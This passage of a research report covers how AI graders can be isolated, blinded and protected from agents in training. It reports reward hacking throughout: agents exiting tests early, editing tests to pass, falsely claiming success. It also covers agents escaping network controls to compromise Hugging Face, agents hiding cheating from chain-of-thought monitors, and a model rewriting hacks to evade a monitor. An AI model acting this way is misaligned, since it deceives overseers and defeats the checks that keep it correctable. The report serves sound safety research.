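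Many of these weaknesses arise because the grader takes its measurements somewhere the agent's code controls. Moving the tests to a clean machine helps, but the agent's code has to run on that machine too. Houlamy and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader into a separate container (an isolated computing environment) and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts.

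SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues' framework, separates running the tests from judging the results. The agent works in one environment. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies only the files the agent changed in its designated work folders into a fresh environment with no network access. The agent's code runs there on the test inputs and returns its outputs. A trusted program outside that environment, the Oracle, holds the expected answers and checks whether the outputs are right.

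In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] picks out every other letter and returns "ace". The test environment receives the expression but not the expected result, "ace". Even if the agent's code takes over that environment, it can't pass by reporting that the test succeeded, because the Oracle checks only the returned value. Each test or group of related tests runs in a fresh environment, so nothing carries over.

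Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of agents' attempts at the tasks. The conversions also came with 429 attacks designed to pass by tampering. SplitBench accepted none of them, which is unsurprising because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected its own attacks. The original graders accepted 230, which shows how exposed they were to tampering.

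In a harder test, adversarial agents could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. Most of the attempts that passed exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

Separation matters even more when the agent's task is to train a model, because the agent then controls the training data and code. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives agents up to 24 hours to improve another AI system. It keeps the test data out of reach, runs the grader in a separate container and blocks access to the outside network. The agent can request scores on a validation set as it works, but the grader runs the final test only once and returns no feedback. PostTrainBench, an earlier benchmark of this type, had reported agents training on the test data. In Peng and colleagues' own comparison, only three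 of eight earlier benchmarks fully enforced a rule keeping the final test inaccessible during development.

A learned reward model needs similar protection. Its weights and code should be on a machine that the agent can't log in to, and the training system should record the agent's actions itself instead of relying on the agent's account of them. The agent must also be unable to write to the store of comparisons. One advantage of a reward model over a test program is that it can often read an answer without running it.

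Isolation depends on the software that enforces it. SplitBench assumes that containers and virtual machines work as configured, although Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents have escaped from containers. A list of permitted sites also doesn't control what an agent does on them. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls through a software repository they were allowed to use. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks.

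Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper. But those designs depend on assumptions that are hard to guarantee, as the self-aggrandizing case shows. The two approaches can be combined, so that an agent that finds a gap in the isolation has less to gain from exploiting it.

### Fooling a grader without touching it

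An agent that can't alter the grader can still exploit its flaws through the work it submits. In most of the successful attacks on SplitBench, the agent's output passed the test without solving the task. Isolating the grader better wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because the fault was in what the test checked.

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents aim for a score they can't tamper with. The agents build predictive models from tabular data. The evaluator keeps the answers for the validation and test data private, reruns each submitted model in a fresh process and scores it once on the hidden test. During the work, a separate process reward combines predictive performance with credit for planning and good coding practice. When the researchers told agents to maximise this reward, it rose by only 0.003 in one version of the experiment and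 0.014 in another. Quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039 respectively, on a scale where 0 is a simple baseline and 1 is a strong reference model.

Another 120 episodes used agents instructed to attack the checks. None of the agents reached private data or altered the protected files, so the isolation held, but hidden-test quality fell by 0.083. The process reward also fell, by 0.027, so these agents weren't successfully gaming it. However, they had not been trained against the reward. Training would let an agent learn by trial and error what the reward overvalues.

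Learned reward models are more exposed to this than SplitBench. The Oracle can compare an output with a known right answer, but a reward model must usually score the output using only the text it is given and what it learned from past judgements.

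## Choosing what the grader is shown

Once the agent can't alter the scoring process, the developer has to decide what to show the grader. The grader needs enough information to tell good work from bad. But training reshapes whatever the agent writes, so each extra piece of its text that the grader sees gives the agent another way to raise its score without improving its work. Other inputs, such as the agent's name, provide no information about an answer's quality and can only bias the grader.

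These choices arise mostly with prompted judges, because scalar reward models usually see only the prompt and the answer. Most of the evidence below also comes from prompted judges.

| Input | What it adds to accuracy | What it opens to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Almost everything, since this is the work itself | Length, tone and stock phrases that the grader overrates |
| The agent's claims about its work | Little, unless they point to evidence the grader can check | False claims of success, which are easier to produce than success |
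| Log of actions | How the agent got its result, such as whether it fixed a program or disabled the tests | Steps that only look diligent, and forged entries if the agent can write to the log |
| Chain of thought | An explanation of puzzling actions, and sometimes an open plan to cheat | Reasoning that misleads the grader or hides the plan |
| Name of the model | Nothing about this particular answer | Favouritism, and answers that pose as another model's |
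| Purpose of the scoring | Nothing, once the grader knows what standard to apply | Leniency or severity that depends on what the score will be used for |

### Claims of success

The grader has to see the final answer, including any claims the agent makes in it about its own work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, show how badly this can go with a prompted judge. They trained small language models to answer health and science questions and scored each answer against a rubric. The judge, a model called Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or not, without explaining why. The reward was

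R = Σ wⱼgⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and gⱼ is 1 if the judge marked it as met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also had criteria with negative weights, which penalised particular mistakes.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing an agent for this training. With imitation, a larger "teacher" model wrote answers designed to score as highly as possible, and the agent learned to reproduce them. With distillation, the agent wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each next word. Only the teacher saw the rubric in both methods. Both agents then went through reinforcement learning with the judge's scores as the reward.

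On the science questions, the imitation agent increasingly claimed to have done the work without doing it. One task asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its possible states. The agent wrote that it had derived the formula and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, but gave only 0.648 to the distillation agent, which wrote out actual formulas.

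After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the imitation agent's answers and 1.7% of the distillation agent's. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer. The imitation agent's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distillation agent's from 0.894 to 0.889. Most of the imitation agent's fall came from the new instructions, which lowered its score to 0.422 before the quotations were checked.

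The size of the fall is hard to interpret. Unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the true score could be lower if the keyword search missed subtler claims. But a judge that must quote evidence may be stricter with honest answers too, and too few of the distillation agent's answers were regraded to measure the difference. In a separate comparison on held-out questions, a different judge discounted unsupported claims in every answer, and 7-billion-parameter agents prepared by imitation and distillation scored 0.815 and 0.829, respectively. The damage evidently depends a lot on the judge, the agent or the stage of training.

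Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's answers contained a few claims of compliance alongside real content. The agent would have copied the habit, and training would have reinforced it whenever the judge accepted a claim as evidence. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that agents first exploit tricks they already produce fairly often.

Changing the teacher's instructions didn't solve the problem. In another run, the teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, but was not told to maximise the score. The imitation agent then learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an explanation and a numerical example, supplied neither, and got full marks. After 896 steps, a rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, though the rule can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading cut the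 average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

False claims can also stop the agent from learning anything better. By step 600 of the first run, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of prompts. Their advantages on the rubric score were therefore zero, so training could no longer favour a real derivation over an answer that only claimed to contain one.

A developer can withhold a separate self-report from the grader, such as a closing message that all the tests pass, or have the grader check it against the evidence. Claims inside the answer are harder to remove, but the developer can instruct the grader from the start to give them no credit. Wang and colleagues used their stricter instructions only to evaluate finished answers. An agent trained against the stricter grader might learn to write text that looks like evidence when quoted.

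### The agent's name and the purpose of the score

Telling a grader who produced an answer could make its grade more accurate. If the grader can't tell whether a proof is correct, knowing that the author usually gets such proofs right would improve its guess. But this doesn't help in training, because all the answers to a prompt normally come from the same agent, and an equal bonus for each would cancel out.

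Hiding the name therefore has no drawback, and it removes the risk that the grader will be more forgiving of some kinds of mistake when a favoured model makes them. The developer also has to look for names inside the answers, because if an agent signs only some of its answers with the name of a respected model, any bonus for that name won't cancel out.

The grader's input should include the purpose of the work. If an explanation is meant for ten-year-olds, for example, that changes what counts as a good one. The input doesn't need to include what the score will be used for, such as training the agent or deciding whether a company releases the agent, and including this information may change the scores that prompted judges give.

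### Logs of actions

An answer may not show how the agent produced it. If a program passes its tests, the agent may have fixed it or made the tests skip the broken part. A log of the agent's commands and edits can show which it did, and the agent can't easily fake the log if the training system keeps it.

Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's training of one of its most advanced models. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it discovered two ways to cheat that spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them.

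Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for cheating. It caught these two hacks 60% of the time when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% of the time when it also saw the chain of thought. The difference was larger for the early exit, which it caught 40% of the time without the chain of thought and 93% with it. About 81% of the alerts it raised without the chain of thought, and 77% of those it raised with it, matched one of the two hacks. These last two figures understate how often the alerts were right, because the monitor was also looking for other kinds of cheating.

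GPT-4o was a monitor here and did not set the reward, but a grader with the same information would presumably miss much of the same cheating and reward it. This is the main drawback of withholding reasoning. Withholding the log as well would give the grader even less evidence.

Rewarding an agent for how its log looks could teach it to imitate careful work without doing it. The process reward in the experiments by Tsymbalov and colleagues, which gave credit for planning and good coding practice, is vulnerable to this. It's safer to use the log to check specific facts, such as whether the agent changed a test file, than to reward apparent diligence.

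### Why developers withhold reasoning

An agent's reasoning can mislead a grader as well as help it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that altering only the reasoning can sharply increase how often prompted judges accept failed work as successful. However, removing the original reasoning made most of the judges less accurate. The share of successes they recognised fell by as much as 13 percentage points, probably because some actions are hard to understand without an explanation.

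Developers have a further reason to withhold the agent's reasoning from the grader during training. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reasoning may contain things that training rewards the agent for leaving out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the agent may learn to leave the intention out of its reasoning too.

Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced agent. The agent had to make a program pass a set of tests, which it was able to edit but had been told not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. An agent rewarded only for passing soon learned to cheat, and it described its plans so openly in its reasoning that a GPT-4o monitor reading only that reasoning caught almost every case.

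They then trained another agent that got the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the agent reasoned about sensible ways to fix the program and then edited a test so that it would always pass.

The agent could hide its cheating partly because the monitor couldn't see its actions and because editing a test takes little planning. More complicated cheating might be harder to carry out without writing down a plan. Early in training, the penalty increased genuine solutions without increasing cheating. A developer could in principle stop at that stage, but would need an independent measure of cheating to know when that stage had ended.

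Baker and colleagues therefore suggest not optimising the chain of thought, even if the resulting agent is somewhat less capable or costs more to run. They call this sacrifice a "monitorability tax". OpenAI likewise says it aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought. Under this approach, an automated grader that sets the reward should not see them.

### Reasoning shown to graders by mistake

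In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders. Anthropic reported that a technical error had let its reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected office work, tasks using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

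In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are learned reward models, so the problem isn't confined to prompted judges. Anthropic doesn't know how much the exposure changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counts this as at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this.

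Redwood thinks someone who read the grader's exact input in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A developer can check many more samples automatically by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

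The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure, ran it on its past training and found that some of its graders, which were language models that scored transcripts, had seen reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, each a record of one attempt at a task.

OpenAI concluded that the graders' accidental access to the model's reasoning was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two pieces of evidence for this. The access had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to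 predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI also reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. A large effect would have been visible, but a small effect on the grader might not show up in the monitorability score and could still matter over a very long training run.

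For example, suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goals without losing them. Its other reasoning wouldn't change, so the monitorability score could stay the same. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed something of this kind.

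Redwood thinks the training may have been so large that even an affected share of fifteen in a million exceeds the amount used in most research on the question. OpenAI also described experiments in which training against reasoning did not change various features of it. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the features OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that rare mentions of bad goals may respond differently to training.

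Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model planned it, but developers would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals. Redwood also notes that some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on evidence it didn't share, so OpenAI's case wouldn't persuade someone who suspected selective reporting.

Withholding a model's reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect that reasoning either. Training on outputs alone can change how a model reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit its habits. Redwood thinks both could easily matter more than the small accidental exposure at OpenAI. In an earlier article, it made a similar guess about Anthropic, whose models sometimes do their thinking in the output, where graders are supposed to see it. More encouragingly, OpenAI's monitorability research found that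 reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But a general measure could miss the loss of rare, important disclosures, which is what worries Redwood.

### A monitor that doesn't set the reward

One compromise is to hide the agent's reasoning from the grader and show it to a separate monitor. The grader scores the answer, using the log where necessary. The monitor reads everything and flags suspicious cases, which people or other software can block or examine, but its verdict is not part of the reward.

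Baker and colleagues used their monitor this way during OpenAI's training run. Its alerts helped them find bugs in the training environments, and both widespread hacks quickly became rare once the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them. Developers can also use alerts to stop a running process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of reasoning and tool use. OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false.

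The separation depends on what happens after an alert. If the developer gives every flagged attempt a score of zero, the monitor becomes part of the reward. Dropping flagged attempts from the training data has a similar effect, because successful cheating with innocent-looking reasoning still gets reinforced while openly planned cheating does not. Even fixing only the bugs the monitor finds could favour cheating it can't detect. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk but had found no evidence of it.

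Anthropic tries to limit the problem by not using its monitors directly to train models or develop fixes. When a monitor finds a problem, staff look for the cause and build a simple, separate test that reproduces the problem. They use that test to develop a fix, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. The monitor's findings still influence training, but only indirectly.

In a stress test, Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Researchers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of the detected hacks to make them harder to spot. With a single attempt, it never got a hack's score below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded with about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hard because the company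 doesn't train against the monitor. Training against it would give an agent far more attempts, though with only a score to learn from.

The monitor didn't reliably detect some hacks, including a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. A monitor can be fooled by unsupported claims, as the grader was, even when it has more information. It also depends on the agent writing down what matters, and Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture. Because the monitor doesn't change the score, cheating it catches keeps earning rewards until someone fixes the environment or stops the run.

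## How a grader can still tell whose work it is scoring

An answer usually reveals who wrote it, even when the agent's name is hidden from the grader. Researchers have measured how much it reveals by training classifiers to name the source of a text, and more recently by prompting language models to do the same. A classifier shows what information the text contains, but not whether a grader would use it. There is much less evidence about trained reward models, partly because they output only a single number and so can't be prompted to name the author.

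### How much the text gives away

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the answers in several ways, including having another language model rewrite them, and trained classifiers on the altered versions.

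| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| The same words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of what identifies a model is how often it uses particular words, including very common ones. Claude, for example, used "the" and "and" less than the other models did. But translating the text replaces every word and barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, so the models must also differ in what they write about. These figures somewhat overstate how well a grader would do, since the classifier was trained on rewritten text and a grader might not be.

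In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried harder to hide the source. Their classifier identified which of eight models wrote an original answer 81.4% of the time, where chance is 12.5%. They paraphrased each answer in full, cut words from both ends, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 55.9%, still more than four times chance.

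How often a classifier can identify the model behind a text also depends on the task. When Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the right model for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9% of rewriting tasks and 39.4% of tasks that combined given sources (chance is again 12.5%). A model that has to rewrite someone else's paragraph has few choices left to make. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier identified which of five models had written a piece of code 95.4% of the time (chance is 20%), even though code might also seem to leave a model few choices.

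### Shared signatures

Models from the same family tend to write alike. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA models used each part of speech about equally often regardless of size, while the BigScience models varied much more. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell four sizes of Qwen2.5 apart with only 59.8% accuracy (chance is 25%). For pairs of Llama models, Modarres and colleagues got between 61% and 72% accuracy (chance is 50%).

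Related models are sometimes easy to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues distinguished a Mistral model from a smaller one distilled from it 99.6% of the time (chance is 50%). According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), even models trained on identical data can differ recognisably, because training involves randomness.

A signature can also pass between unrelated models through training data. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier then told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time (chance is 50%), so each had picked up distinctive traits from its source. This complicates the advice to use an unrelated grader, because a grader from another company may still share the agent's style if one was trained on the other's outputs.

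### Whether graders pick up the signature

Early tests suggested that prompted models mostly don't recognise who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a given text. Their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance, and most of them rarely identified any text as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which models had some ability to recognise their own outputs, and another in which they just picked whichever answer they thought was best.

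Newer models do far better at a slightly different task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then prompted models to say who had written each one, without a list to choose from. The best three, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is no fixed chance rate without a list, but always giving the same answer would be right for only one of the three companies.

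For the other eight companies, no model named the right company more than 35% of the time. The best three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, which fits Anthropic's reports that the developers of those two models had trained on Claude's outputs. GPT-6.1 Sol was much weaker overall and named the right company for only 59% of the texts from the big three.

These results conflict less with *Know Thyself?* than they seem to. Even Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, compared with 64% of texts by three older models. A model's training data presumably contains plenty of text by its predecessors and little or none by the model itself. A grader may therefore recognise its family's style without being able to tell that it wrote the answer itself.

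Removing names doesn't reliably hide human authors either. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose text and authorship had never been public. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. A random pick from all 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

In all these experiments, researchers asked the model directly about authorship, which a grader that only has to give a score may never consider. But a model can represent authorship internally without being asked about it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in a small Llama chat model that corresponded to recognising its own text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the model claim or deny that it had written something. Developers often build reward models from chat models, so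 a reward model could inherit such a pattern, but this experiment didn't test a reward model.

### Four kinds of identity cue

The cues to authorship that a developer can remove most easily are context cues, which lie outside the answer. Examples are a prompt format that only one model uses, a task name, a folder path, and a batch of work that all comes from the same place. Removing them doesn't change the work. The Israeli examiners had a context cue when they received a whole classroom's booklets together. In an early test by Desai and colleagues, the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it correctly named that person as the author of a text, so the researchers ran nearly all their experiments without the tool.

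Style cues include word choice, punctuation, layout and stock phrases. In the texts that Desai and colleagues collected, GPT models tended to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude put spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixed curly and straight quotation marks. Software can standardise such details but can't easily standardise vocabulary. When Modarres and colleagues stripped out formatting, punctuation and capitals and trimmed both ends of each answer, the accuracy of a classifier that used only layout and structure fell from 52.4% to 25.6%. The accuracy of one that used words and letter sequences fell less, from 80.1% to 67.8%. Chance accuracy was 12.5% for both.

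Familiarity is how predictable the text is to the grader. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and tends to assign high probabilities to words it would have written itself. A grader could therefore respond differently to its own writing without relying on any particular phrase or inferring who the author is. A scalar reward model no longer outputs these probabilities, but its internal state may still reflect how predictable the text was.

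Content cues are the hardest to remove because they are part of what the grader has to judge. They include the facts and examples a model chooses and, most importantly, answers the grader would have given itself. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared captions that several models wrote for the same images. Claude's captions often mentioned lighting, while Gemini's often mentioned the camera angle. A classifier identified which of four models wrote a full caption 99.5% of the time (chance is 25%). Reducing each caption to a list of keywords removed most of its style, but a classifier still identified which of three models wrote it 93% of the time (chance is 33%).

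### Why removing one cue isn't enough

Suppose a grader starts with a 50% probability that an answer came from its own model, and the answer contains a phrase that appears in 30% of that model's texts and 3% of other models' texts. Because the phrase is ten times as common in its own model's texts, the odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or a probability of 91%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 100:1, or 99%. If the developer deletes one of the two cues, the probability falls only to 91%.

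Real cues overlap, so the second one usually adds less than this. A model that uses many bullet points may also use many headings, so seeing both isn't much more informative than seeing one. But a text contains many cues, and weak ones add up. Twenty independent cues, each only 1.2 times as common in one model's texts, would multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raise a 50% probability to 97%. This is probably why a classifier can do so well from shuffled words alone. It also means that a developer who deletes telltale phrases may leave most of the evidence in place.

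Deletion can even create a cue. If the developer removes headings from the agent's answers but not from other models' answers, the lack of headings points to the agent. Any cleaning should therefore apply to every answer the grader sees.

### What would count as a successful blind

A blind doesn't have to make the author unrecognisable. It succeeds if, among works of equal quality, the score carries no information about who wrote them. In symbols,

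P(S | Q, A) = P(S | Q)

where S is the score, Q is the true quality of the work and A is its author. Once the quality is known, learning the author shouldn't change what score one expects. A grader that recognises the author and ignores the fact meets this standard.

Quality has to be held fixed because some authors are better than others. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another answers 40%, and a perfect grader accepts all the right answers and only those. If both models submit the same number of answers, two-thirds of the accepted ones come from the better model. The score is therefore evidence of who the author is, but only because it measures quality.

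If a grader's scores were independent of which model wrote the answer, it would have to accept the same share of answers from both models. If it accepted 60% from each, it would have to reject at least a quarter of the better model's correct answers and accept wrong ones from the weaker model. A developer who tried to erase every trace of the author from the text would face the same problem, because correctness is itself a clue to which model wrote an answer and would have to be erased too.

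In the caption experiment, Tao and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from the captions. A classifier given the pictures could identify which of three models had written the original caption only about 50% of the time (chance is 33%). But the pictures had also lost much of what distinguished the captions, including fine detail, colour, texture and the arrangement of objects. Using summaries to hide authorship has the same drawback. A summary of a proof may hide the author's style, but it also leaves out the steps that the grader needs to check.

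In training, one agent usually writes all the answers, so A never varies and the formula holds however the grader behaves. A more useful version replaces the author with how strongly an answer resembles a particular model's work. Two equally good answers should then get the same score even if one looks more like the grader's own writing. To test this, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the grader. Questions with known answers can provide one, as can pairs of answers that differ only in an edit people consider harmless. Both are harder to get for the open-ended work that learned reward models usually score.

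### Rewriting answers before the grader sees them

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether small edits could stop prompted judges from favouring their own answers. Models read a long passage, answered a multiple-choice question about it and gave a reason. Each judge then compared its own answer with a competitor's in cases where exactly one was correct. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if its choice changed. The study focused on harmful self-preference, where the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

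First, a different model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made all five of the main judges more accurate when their own answer was wrong. Four further judges also improved, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral-Small gained the most, going from 26.8% to 33.5%. That is a surprisingly large effect for two words, but three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

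The edits might have worked by making the judge's answer worse, so Mahbub and Feng checked for this in two ways. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the edits and found no difference in quality. Edits to a judge's own answers also affected its judgments much more than edits to other models' answers did. The edits did little harm to overall accuracy. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, and the largest fall was 2.8 points.

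It's less clear that the edits worked by preventing the judges from recognising their own answers. When asked which answer was theirs, the four additional judges were right only 1 to 3 points less often after the edits. The synonyms may instead have made the text less familiar, which could affect a judge even if it never identifies the author.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise, having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. This increased harmful self-preference. With no difference in style to go on, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, which in these cases was the wrong one. The paraphrases may also have been worse than the originals, since the human check covered only the synonyms.

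Style still mattered when it conflicted with the judge's own choice of answer. In another test, the researchers paired the competitor's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with one written by the competitor. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct answer, apparently because its explanation was in their own style.

A grader that judges option B correct should prefer an answer that chooses B. Most of its correct judgements come from this preference for answers that match its own, so the preference isn't simply a bias to remove. If the grader's own judgement is wrong, hiding the author can't help. The developer needs an answer key or another grader that doesn't make the same mistake.

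Edits that preserve an answer's function can also help with code. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs without changing their outputs. When a Llama-3.3-70B judge's own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, restyling raised the judge's accuracy from 39% to 50%, but a Llama-3.1-70B judge's accuracy stayed at 37%.

During training, a developer could have a third model lightly reword every answer before the grader scores it. Mahbub and Feng didn't test rewording both answers in a pair, so it's uncertain how much this would help. Heavier paraphrasing removes more of the author's style, but the grader is then partly scoring the paraphraser. If the paraphraser fixes a confusing sentence, the grader rewards the agent for clarity its answer lacked.

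### Adversarial blinding

Another approach changes the grader and leaves the answers alone. In adversarial blinding, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the author from the grader's internal representation of an answer. The grader learns to score well while making the adversary fail. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The adversary reads the grader's internal representation and adjusts itself to predict the author more accurately.
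2. The grader adjusts itself to reduce L(score) − λ · L(author), where L(score) is its error on the human preferences it is learning, L(author) is the adversary's error, and λ sets how much weight blinding gets.

The minus sign means the grader benefits when the adversary does badly. If even a strong adversary ends up doing no better than guessing, the representation contains little usable information about the author.

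This simple version has the problem described above: a grader can defeat the adversary by discarding evidence of quality. One solution is to tell the adversary how good each answer is and penalise the grader only for what the adversary can predict about authorship beyond what quality reveals. The developer can also show the adversary the final score instead of the grader's internal representation, which matches the criterion for a successful blind more closely. Both versions require quality labels that the developer trusts. They also require answers from several models, because an adversary can't learn to tell authors apart if every answer comes from one agent. The agent keeps changing during training, so it may develop cues that the adversary never saw.

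The name comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which suggested that adversarial techniques could prevent an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, making the reward harder to hack. Blinding the grader to the agent uses the same technique in the opposite direction.

Later work on graders has mostly used other methods. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also uses an adversary, but to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for superficial features that a trained reward model favours, adds them to the worse answer in each pair, and trains the reward model to keep preferring the better one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies a similar idea to generative judges, using reinforcement learning to train them to choose correctly despite misleading cues.

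*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works without retraining the reward model. It compares the model's internal activity on pairs of answers that differ in style, identifies the features that respond to style, and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. Across six trained reward models, this raised accuracy on the hard questions in a standard test by an average of 7.3 percentage points without hurting overall performance. The paper notes that cruder suppression makes reward models worse, because style and substance are entangled in their internal activity. Adversarial blinding would have to deal with the same entanglement.

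None of these four methods trains an adversary to predict the author, so they don't show whether adversarial blinding would work on a reward model. They do suggest that developers can make a grader less sensitive to style without first hiding who wrote the answer. The grader could still favour answers that it would itself have given.

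## What graders do with the information they infer

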